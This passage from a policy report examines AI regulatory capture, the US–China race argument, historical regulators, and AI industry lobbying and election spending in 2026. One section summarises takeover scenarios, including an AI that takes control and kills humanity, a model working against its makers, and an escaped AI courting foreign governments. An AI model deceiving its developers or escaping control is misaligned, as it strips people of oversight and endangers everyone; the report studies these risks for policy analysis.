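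The American lead has therefore lasted longer than Abiri's figures suggested, but a lead of some months is a poor basis for betting that rules dropped during the race can be restored later. A pause of the same length would erase the lead. The leader must keep moving to stay ahead, so it never reaches a point where it can safely restore the rules.

That could change if the lead began to compound, which can happen when advanced AI speeds up further AI research or when widespread use earns money for more investment. RAND, a US research institute, modelled competing blocs and found that they converge under some conditions, while under others the gap grows irreversibly. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman write that experts are still divided over whether rivals can quickly copy breakthroughs or will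 find it slower and costlier to catch up.

On whether rules slow companies down, Abiri points to regulators that made approval faster. The UK's financial regulator set up a scheme for testing new products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. The median review time for a new drug in the US fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These cases show that regulators work faster when they are well run, but the companies object to having to wait for a regulator at all.

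Abiri also rejects the belief that Chinese companies develop AI without restraint. China has required security assessments of public AI services since 2023, and the search company Baidu waited about six months for approval of its chatbot. This undermines the claim that regulation burdens only Western companies, but it also shows that an approval rule can delay a release by as much as the whole American lead. Later Chinese models mostly passed within weeks, once developers knew which documents to supply, so the delay depends heavily on the rule's design and the regulator's experience. It is plausible that requiring approval before release slows development, but much less plausible that a duty to report accidents does.

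Whether speed brings a net gain in security depends partly on how long the lead lasts. If rivals copy a dangerous capability within months, the leader has gained little and helped spread the danger. Abiri expects deregulation to make disinformation and cyberattacks easier in the near term, then biological weapons, and eventually to leave governments unable to control the most advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues add that faster automation of warfare would make crises harder to manage. These are forecasts, so the evidence for them is less direct than the measurements of the gap.

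### The argument for staying ahead

Officials who want to stay ahead may still accept that AI is dangerous. When asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Senate in 2023 that AI posed grave threats to national security within a few years, but that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries. The political scientist Sarah Kreps goes further in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), arguing that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable.

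*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) opposes a race but gives a clear example of the case for seeking a lead. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A government that considers those outcomes equally bad will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. It could do so even if it fully understood the danger and nobody had lobbied it.

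A lead might also improve safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are known, a leader who is further ahead takes more precautions. A government could try to build a large lead now and later give up some of it to allow time for careful testing.

Katzke and Futerman reply that the lead would be dangerous for the same reason it was valuable. A superintelligence that gave its owner a decisive military advantage would threaten every rival's nuclear deterrent. Rivals who saw it coming might attack data centres or steal the technology. They would be most likely to hold back if they thought they could win, but then the race would be close and leave no time for safety. A decisive advantage would also require AI to improve very rapidly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

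They therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing even when the other holds back. In the 10% and 20% example, the decision depends on distrust, and inspections that lowered the 20% to below 10% would reverse it.

The argument for staying ahead is a reasonable objection to long approval delays that bind only one country. It also supports strict rules against theft, because a stolen model ends the lead. It gives little reason to abolish rules that delay a company by a few days. And if a government plans to win first and regulate afterwards, the industry may by then be strong enough to block regulation, by Callander's reasoning.

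### Who ends up in charge

Scenario writers follow such choices further and describe who ends up with power. The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), imagines a leading American company called OpenBrain. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain's AI takes control and kills all humans with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the US government combines the leading AI projects and brings in outside experts. The resulting superintelligence obeys senior OpenBrain and government officials, which *AI 2027* describes as giving them power over humanity's fate.

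AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the story by giving OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind. After a faulty AI update to hospital software kills four patients, Congress requires companies to give their models to the Department of Energy for security tests. When evidence grows that OpenBrain's best model is working against its makers, the president orders the company to shut it down. He later uses the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry in the name of national defence, to make OpenBrain sell most of its computing power to a competitor. A committee of officials and company leaders then makes the decisions that affect national security.

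The competitor gives the president a choice that a single supplier would not, which fits Laffont and Tirole's result that a company gains less from influence when the state can do without that company. But in the scenario, the shutdown also puts the United States behind China for the first time.

Katzke and Futerman do not present a scenario like this, but they say that the few people who controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. Those people could be in one company, at the head of a project or in part of the security establishment. Katzke and Futerman think this advantage would make a successful coup far more likely. They think a race makes the problem worse because it requires speed and secrecy, which keep the public out.

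Assuming no international agreement limits dangerous AI, other forecasters expect the superpowers to sponsor the race heavily, through national projects or private companies. In their forecast, one state then dominates the world, AI escapes human control, or a losing state starts a war to stop the leader. Smaller countries would have no recourse against the winner, even if it were an ally.

The AI 2027 team has since published a path it prefers, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this scenario, Rodriguez and Cox report, the United States and China agree on a verified deal, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, with its power spread widely. Several companies in several countries would advance slowly and openly instead of racing in secret, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan depends on governments still being able to bind their companies.

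| Scenario or argument | Who holds power |
|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | The AI |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | Senior company and government officials together |
| AI Futures Project, several close competitors | In the US, a joint committee; elsewhere, an escaped AI courts foreign governments |
| Katzke and Futerman | One company, a project's leader or part of the security establishment |
| Race sponsored by superpowers | One state, an uncontrolled AI, or no clear winner after a war |
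| AI 2040: Plan A | Many companies and states, under a US–China agreement |

Companies win by lobbying in almost none of these accounts. The joint committees are closer to a merger, in which company leaders gain public power and officials gain control over the companies. The public could lose its influence this way without either side capturing the other.

A scenario can show that each step could follow from the one before, but not that the whole path is likely. If a scenario has six steps and each has an 80% chance of following the last, the whole scenario has only a 26% chance of coming true. Adding detail makes it less probable, even though it also makes it more vivid. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that 2027 was roughly their most likely year for human-level general AI, while their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

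Agreement between the scenarios is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same group produced several of them and most assume that AI will improve very rapidly once it can do AI research. If progress is gradual, Katzke and Futerman expect other states to keep pace, so no company or committee would gain overwhelming power. Lobbying, contracts and control of information would then matter more to who governs AI.

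## Historical cases: industries that were regulated early, late or in the name of security

If an early start protects a regulator from capture, agencies founded while their industries were young should have stayed independent for longer than agencies founded late. Bernstein's influential life-cycle theory, set out in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), predicts that they lose their independence anyway. In this theory, public anger over some abuse slowly builds until a law is passed. The new commission is energetic but inexperienced, and the industry fights it. Once the public loses interest, the commission settles into routine and needs the companies' cooperation to do its work. In old age it protects the industry as it stands.

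Bernstein partly blamed the commissions' independence. A commission that stands apart from the president and the parties has few allies when companies pressure it, so shielding a regulator from politicians could make capture easier.

On this theory, early regulation delays capture but does not permanently prevent it. That delay might be enough for AI if the most dangerous decisions are made in the regulator's first decade and a race does not also speed up capture.

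### Airlines: early rules that kept newcomers out

In 1938 the United States had 16 trunk airlines, which ran scheduled national and international services. Railways still dominated passenger travel, and according to FindLaw (1998), people thought the new industry needed protection and subsidy as well as regulation. The airlines also wanted a law providing these. Congress set up the agency that became the Civil Aeronautics Board. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Deregulation and Its Consequences* lists awarding routes and limiting entry into new markets among the board's main functions.

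An airline that wanted to fly a new route had to convince the board that the route needed more service. The airlines already flying it usually argued that it could not support more, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. By the mid-1970s the board had refused nearly a hundred petitions for new service, and no new trunk airline had entered the market. Stigler expected industries to prefer this kind of control over entry to other favours.

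Bernstein's life-cycle account fits only the board's later years. The board limited entry from the start because Congress had meant it to protect the airlines. Weingast (1978) treats this "cartel by design" explanation as a rival to Bernstein's and offers a third, in which the agency responds to voters. On this account, producers dominate an agency when its work no longer affects how people vote. If a large group of voters starts to care again, politicians gain by serving them, and the captured agency can recover.

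The end of the board fits Weingast's model best. As inflation made cheap fares popular, a Senate subcommittee concluded that a law from the Depression, when people viewed competition "with suspicion and disfavor", no longer served the public. In 1975 the board let small charter airlines compete with the regulated carriers and let American Airlines cut fares by up to 45%. According to the Library of Congress (2022), the success of these trials led to the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. The board closed at the end of 1984.

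Capture was therefore reversible, although reversing it took four decades. Congress ended it by abolishing the regulator, which made sense because the harm was high fares. Abolition would make little sense for an agency meant to prevent disasters, and Congress left aircraft safety to a separate agency.

### Nuclear power: one agency to promote and to police

Fear of a rival shaped American nuclear regulation from the beginning. A 1946 law gave the government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology and put the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge. By 1953 officials worried that the Soviet Union might lead in civilian nuclear power. AEC commissioner Thomas Murray warned that countries short of energy would move closer to the Soviet Union if it won the "nuclear power race".

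Congress opened nuclear technology to private companies in 1954. It told the Atomic Energy Commission to continue making weapons, to promote commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. An official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), judges that these functions proved incompatible within a single agency.

The companies were not pushing for fast growth at this point, because utilities saw high costs, unanswered technical questions and little chance of early profit. To attract them, the AEC offered research in its own laboratories, subsidies for their research and seven years' free use of nuclear fuel. It also tried to keep its safety rules light. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great danger was that the technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

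A permit decision in 1956 showed that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) put promoting nuclear power ahead of ensuring its safety. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced design, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. Before the commission had decided, its chairman told Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The commission then voted three to one to grant a conditional permit. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the commission would not ordinarily grant a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay an important programme. The AEC also refused to give the panel's report to the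 governor of Michigan.

Congress regained some influence over reactor safety the next year. General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant already under construction unless the government insured reactor owners against accidents. Congress agreed to provide $500 million of cover on top of the $60 million that private insurers offered. Senator Clinton Anderson added conditions to the bill that gave the safety panel a basis in law, made its reports public, and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three conditions but accepted them to save the insurance. A legislature can evidently get a reluctant agency to accept safety rules by tying them to a subsidy.

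The early start did not prepare the AEC for the boom that followed. Manufacturers sold four reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967, and the new designs were often four or five times as large as any reactor already running. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%. Utilities complained bitterly about delays, and the larger reactors raised safety questions that nobody had studied.

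One of those questions was whether emergency cooling would work if a pipe broke. The AEC had diverted money from safety research on existing designs to the fast breeder reactor. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested a small electrically heated model of a reactor core, nine inches long instead of the usual 144. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result was only a warning. But the AEC tried to keep the result quiet, withholding it even from the congressional committee that oversaw its work.

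The AEC hid evidence to protect its own programme and needed no reward from a company, unlike the agency in Laffont and Tirole's model. Walker and Wellock also describe officials who took safety seriously and imposed many requirements that the industry opposed. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires deliberate action by the industry, the AEC of the 1950s was hardly captured. A government that believes it is in a race can weaken its own safety rules before companies ask it to.

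### How separation came about and came undone

The AEC began to change before Congress broke it up. In June 1971 it proposed design targets that would cut permitted radioactive releases from plants by a factor of about 100. A month later a federal court ruled that the AEC's narrow reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery of the Act". The agency's new chairman, James Schlesinger, then told industry executives not to expect the AEC to fight their battles.

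Congress split the agency in 1974. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) explained the split as a response to growing criticism of a "basic conflict" between regulating the industry and developing its technology. But President Nixon also hoped that a separate regulator would license plants faster after the Arab oil embargo. Both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted the split, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the safety regulator that the split created.

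Walker and Wellock find that the NRC's safety judgements were harder to override than those of the AEC's staff. But the NRC was still not well informed. In 1979 a stuck valve and operators' mistakes caused about half of a reactor core to melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. After the accident, the NRC tightened operator training, set up an office to review data from working plants and stationed at least two inspectors at each site.

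The separation between regulating and promoting nuclear power lasted about fifty years. In 2024, Congress told the NRC, with support from both parties, not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. President Trump's order of May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, went much further. It added "facilitating nuclear power" to the NRC's mission, set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and required the NRC to cut its safety panel to the legal minimum. Its stated reasons included dependence on geopolitical rivals and the electricity needs of AI.

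Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners the following month. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the White House now reviews the agency's draft rules and that officials from the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, sit on the board steering its reform. More than 400 staff left in about a year and nearly 60 joined, according to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected members of independent commissions from dismissal at will (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Any plan for a separate American AI agency now has to take that ruling into account.

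The NRC has since written much of the order into its rules. One rule lets it rely on safety approvals that the Energy and War Departments have already given to demonstration reactors. In November 2026 it announced another, which limits the safety panel (the one the AEC overrode in 1956) mainly to new designs and significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

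It is hard to say whether this is state control or capture. The president openly commands the regulator, and White House review has delayed a fusion power rule that the industry was waiting for. But ProPublica found that nuclear companies saw drafts of Trump's nuclear orders and could suggest changes. The administration wanted more reactors anyway, so the companies may only have influenced the details.

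The case for reform has some merit, because rules written for huge water-cooled plants fit small reactors badly. The NRC (2026) describes itself as "built for speed without sacrificing safety". Its loss of independence is much clearer than any loss of safety, but new reactors take years to build, so it is too early for accident records to show whether safety has suffered.

### Embryo research: early rules that largely held

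The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in Britain in 1978. A government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock reported in 1984, and Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990. The Act set up the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to license clinics and research, and it banned research on embryos beyond 14 days. To limit the influence of the people it regulates, the Act bars doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the authority and restricts them to fewer than half of the other seats. They must hold at least a third of those seats so that the authority has enough expertise.

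The scheme has lasted. Parliament amended it in 2008 but left the basic system untouched, according to a chair of the HFEA in the authority's *The role of the regulator*. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, credits the Warnock report's ethical groundwork for how long the Act has lasted. Britain was not racing a military rival in fertility treatment, and the HFEA had no duty to make the industry grow.

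The 14-day rule was also easy to obey, because for most of its history scientists could not keep embryos alive that long in a laboratory. Now they increasingly can, and the HFEA has recommended a longer limit. The recommendation could be a sensible response to new knowledge, or the authority may have adopted the researchers' point of view. Either way, the rule was barely tested in its first 25 years. Early limits on AI could likewise look secure until companies are able to exceed them.

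The Act does less to control the commercial side of fertility treatment, which has grown much larger since 1990. The same chair found no mention in the Act of patients or their safety. The Progress Educational Trust's *Is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority fit for purpose* argues that the authority's primary purpose is to protect the embryo. Lawmakers regulated what worried them at the time, and the law did not keep up with the market.

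### Derivatives: rules that came after the crash

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the risk that a borrower will default. Banks traded many of them directly with one another and with customers instead of on an exchange. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who headed the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked publicly whether this market needed more rules. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission objected, and Congress temporarily barred her commission from acting.

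In 2000 Congress exempted most of the over-the-counter derivatives market from regulation. The contracts already had a face value of tens of trillions of dollars, and the market's defenders had warned that new rules would drive business abroad. Worldwide, the face value rose from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008. The insurer AIG had sold protection against defaults without holding enough money to pay, and the US government had to rescue it.

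The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crash, called the 2000 law a key turning point leading to the crisis. The commission's Republican members dissented, rejecting the view that too little regulation was the main explanation. The banks lobbied for the law, but Alan Greenspan, the head of the Federal Reserve, had long trusted markets to regulate themselves, so here too it is hard to separate the industry's influence from officials' own beliefs.

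Congress restored control in 2010 by requiring traders to report these contracts and to settle many of them through central clearing houses. The industry was richer than it had been in 1998, but it lost because the crash had made voters care, which reopened Callander's window for regulation.

### The missile gap: a race that sold weapons

The missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles, shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can serve an industry, although no safety regulator was involved. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence forecasts said it could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave higher estimates than the other services. Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, warned of the gap using figures from a former aide who had become an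 executive at Convair, the maker of the Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election.

President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, partly because of secret U-2 spy plane photographs that he could not publish. Satellite photographs settled the question. A September 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

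Much of the original error was honest, since the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missiles and nobody could count them. The Air Force, its contractors and Kennedy still gained from it. The government corrected the error with information it collected itself, without relying on anyone who sold missiles. The correction did not reverse the build-up, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. An AI company that exaggerated China's progress might likewise keep its contracts after the truth came out.

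### The Boeing 737 MAX: a regulator that relied on the company

The US government began to regulate aircraft safety in 1926, when commercial flying was new. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took over the work in 1958. It also had a duty to promote aviation until 1996, when Congress made safety the agency's priority after a crash in Florida killed 110 people. By then the FAA had long let manufacturers' employees carry out some of its checks, because it lacked the staff and specialised knowledge to do them all. It delegated more of this work to them in the 2000s.

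Boeing rushed to develop the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus. One of the plane's systems could push its nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor, and Boeing left the system out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA's oversight was grossly insufficient. In a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA, 39% of those who answered said they had felt undue pressure. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA calculated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

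Weeks before the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, Congress passed a law to delegate more of the FAA's certification work to manufacturers. In December 2020, it reversed course and gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf, and gave those employees more protection from their managers. The FAA's duty to promote aviation had ended more than twenty years before the crash, so the failure came from the agency's dependence on Boeing's knowledge. A public body that relies on developers' staff and data to test AI models could fail in the same way.

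### Timing or separation?

| | Little or no link to security | Tied to security |
|---|---|---|
| Early rules | Airline routes: protected existing airlines for 40 years<br>Embryo research: largely held<br>Aircraft safety: weakened later through delegation | Nuclear power: weak under a dual mandate, stricter after public pressure and separation, independence lost from 2025 |
| Late rules or none | Derivatives: blocked until after the crash | Missile makers: no safety rules at issue; government corrected its estimates but kept buying |

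Timing alone explains little in these cases. Airlines and embryo research were both regulated early, with nearly opposite results. The regulators' duties explain the difference better, because the airline board had to foster its industry and the HFEA did not. The AEC also had to both promote and regulate its industry, in a more dangerous field. In Japan, ProPublica notes, investigators of the 2011 Fukushima accident blamed the close relationship between the nuclear industry and its regulator, which sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

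Separating regulation from promotion has limits too. Born's commission did not have to promote derivatives, but Congress and the rest of the government overruled it. The FAA no longer had a duty to promote aviation, but it depended on Boeing's engineers. A president took away the NRC's independence. A separate regulator seems to need its own source of information and politicians willing to defend it, and Bernstein worried that independent commissions would lack both.

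These comparisons are weak evidence. Historians and inquiries study spectacular failures more than regulators that did their job, so the list probably makes capture look more common than it is. Some classifications are also debatable. For example, the airline board may have been captured, or it may have done what Congress designed it to do. Derivatives are the only example of late regulation, so the table cannot show how much earlier regulation would have helped.

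The change in nuclear regulation after 1974 is better evidence, because it shows the same industry under two arrangements. But the courts, the environmental movement and the AEC's own reforms had begun to tighten safety before the AEC was split, so the split explains only part of the improvement. In none of these cases did a government try to regulate an industry late while depending on it for national security, as governments would with AI if they waited.

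## Records of influence: interviews, press coverage, lobbying and elections

Researchers and journalists have tried to measure how much influence AI companies have today by interviewing policy experts, classifying press reports and adding up what the companies spend on lobbying and elections. Most of what they found concerns link 3, in which companies gain money, access and control of information. Evidence that this influence changed a law is much harder to find.

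### What policy experts saw in 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with experts about how companies were trying to influence US policy on general-purpose AI. The interviews took place in early 2024, more than a year before the first big AI super PAC. Most of the experts were American, and they included a congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industries influence policy and asked which mattered most.

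| Channel | Interviews that named it (of 17) | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer officials towards certain problems, standards or solutions |
| Advocacy | 13 | Hold private meetings, dinners and panels, or work through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund research, supply computing power, promote scholars who already agree with them |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold facts about models and training data, publicise flattering examples |
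| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Pay for sponsored articles, host events with news outlets |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Give money to candidates, offer officials speaking engagements |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delay the work of bodies that set technical standards |
| Information overload | 1 | Send officials more comments than they can assess |

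One reported form of agenda-setting is the race argument. Grantmakers at a technology foundation said companies regularly tell policymakers to avoid regulating general-purpose AI so that the United States can win an "AI arms race" with China. Deliberately using fear of losing that race to escape regulation would count towards capture, but one interview and a press report are weak evidence that companies do this.

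Other experts described companies promoting their own voluntary safety policies as models for the law, or keeping discussions focused on engineering details. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The experts disagreed about how much it mattered that people move between government and industry. Two independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official known as a critic of the technology industry. He later joined the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the EU's AI Act.

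Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, for example through exemptions for particular companies. Another worry was that regulators would fail to enforce the rules they had. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors, and an economist in one of them thought such barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. This is some evidence against the view that early rules would mainly serve the largest companies. But the former staffer thought large companies might want their existing practices written into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up.

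Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured US policy at that point. They also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to legal certainty. So little agreement on what the public interest is makes Carpenter and Moss's test harder to apply.

Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. Experts naming a channel also doesn't show that it works. The count for donations is probably low because of when the interviews took place. One interviewee said that donations were not yet a dominant channel but were likely to come, and the industry later spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections.

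### What a count of press reports can show

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, took a different approach. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, looked for them in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The mechanisms fall into five categories:

- Direct influence on policy, such as lobbying, private meetings and political donations.
- Conflicting involvement, as when officials own part of a company that they regulate.
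- Market influence, as when a dominant company sets standards that others have to follow.
- Elusion of law, such as ignoring privacy law or reading it in a self-serving way.
- Influence over knowledge and public debate, such as exaggerating what AI can do or playing down its risks.

The last two categories came up most often. Birhane and colleagues also recorded the arguments that accompanied these mechanisms, which they found in 49 articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, and the second was complaints about red tape, in 15. Appeals to the national interest, including talk of an AI race, came third. In the press coverage, at least, companies and their allies relied more on objections any industry might make than on the threat from a rival state.

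The totals depend on how the researchers chose the articles. They drew 25 at random from 100 they had collected because the articles dealt with regulation and capture. The other 75 in the sample were Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. The researchers kept reports with words such as "antitrust", "Musk" or "summit" in the title, then selected those that looked relevant. Articles from the researchers' collection averaged 3.2 instances each, and the Reuters reports averaged 2.3. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and only 3% of the second. The gap is so large that the study can't be used to estimate how common lobbying is.

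The coding was also uncertain. Two people read each article separately, and at first they recorded exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, but another team using the same list might well get a different total.

Many of the 249 instances would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. A company that ignores copyright law has evaded a rule without gaining any influence over the people who wrote it. A minister who repeats an industry slogan may have believed it already. Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, but they acknowledge their study does not measure how much capture occurs or whether any mechanism changed a regulation. Their list of mechanisms is more useful than their count of instances, because investigators can use it to decide what to look for.

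### Lobbying

Lobbying totals come from official disclosures, so they involve less judgement. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026 by the Washington watchdog POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three companies had spent about $37 million since the beginning of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

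These sums are small for companies of this size. It is also hard to tell from the totals what the companies wanted. US disclosure forms list the bills and topics a company lobbied on, but the company does not have to report which side it took or how much it spent on each bill.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia do not all want the same rules, so part of the $7.5 million may have paid for lobbyists to argue against one another. Nvidia wants to sell chips abroad, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. But Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

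Companies may also be spending more on lobbying because they are in political trouble. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, about half of which aimed to reduce its harms. Companies have more reason to hire lobbyists when they expect new rules, so a company that is losing a policy argument may spend more than one that is winning.

Figures on access have a similar limit. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. In Brussels, industry accounted for 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year. Industry's greater access did not stop the EU from adopting its AI Act the next year, though it may have changed the details of the law.

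### Two networks of AI election money

Two networks of super PACs led the AI industry's spending on the 2026 congressional elections. The first, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with support from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. It wants light regulation and uniform national rules that override state laws.

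The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit parent organisation, Public First Action. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against regulation, according to the radio station WYSU (2026).

The writer Molly White, who runs the newsletter Citation Needed, tracks both networks through their Federal Election Commission filings. The table combines figures from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*.

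| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Brockman and his wife, $25 million together | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, $1 million; several Anthropic researchers |
| Spending for or against candidates | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Largest item | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

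The networks claim to have raised more than their filings show. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported that Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* for that period lists $50.3 million received by the main committee, $11.0 million spent and $39.3 million left. Affiliated nonprofits could hold the rest, but they do not have to name their donors, so outsiders cannot check. A group that hopes to deter politicians also has a reason to advertise the largest total it can.

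Public First's money is also hard to trace. Its Democratic arm had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*. About three quarters came from Public First Action, which does not have to disclose its donors. Anthropic gave on the condition that the nonprofit not use the money to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Other donors, mostly unnamed, must therefore have paid for the campaigning, although a restricted gift can free other money for elections.

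### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a state legislator who sponsored New York's AI safety law, sought the Democratic nomination for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against him. This was more than two fifths of the $50.7 million they spent in all the primaries.

Most of that money supported Bores. By December, Transformer had raised its estimate of Public First's spending on his behalf to $15.0 million. Other super PACs that favoured AI safeguards had added about $2.5 million by early June, according to Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*. But Bores lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

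It is unclear whether the advertisements made any difference. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that polls from the two camps gave very different results. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) suggested that the messages mainly raised Bores's profile in a crowded field.

The voters did not clearly reject AI regulation. An early advertisement attacked state AI laws like the one Bores had sponsored. But one of his supporters complained in an appeal, *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, that his opponents avoided the subject of AI safety and criticised him for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company. A co-founder of Palantir was one of Leading the Future's backers.

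### The November results

Reports of the November elections often combined AI money with cryptocurrency money. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the two industries' super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the following morning. The PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side in those twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

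*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of the $250 million to crypto. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats. Leading the Future and Public First spent about $61 million of that, and smaller groups spent the rest. The two industries are not always easy to separate, since a crypto billionaire funded one of the super PACs that campaigned for AI regulation.

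Crypto groups account for even more of the losses. They spent more than $64 million on a Senate race in Ohio, where they opposed the winner, the Democrat Sherrod Brown. AI groups spent about $7 million in the nine lost races, by White's figures, which is less than a tenth of the money on the losing side. More than half of the AI groups' money went to Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

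Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by October 26 and reported $34 million in hand across its network, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's figures. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million.

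The losses are also weak evidence that AI money backfired, because Democrats won control of Congress and most of the AI money in close Senate races supported Republicans. Stan reports that most Republicans lost regardless of which AI network supported them. For example, Public First's candidate in Alabama lost after the network spent $960,000 on his primary, and the Republican it opposed in Colorado also lost.

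### Why spending is a poor measure of influence

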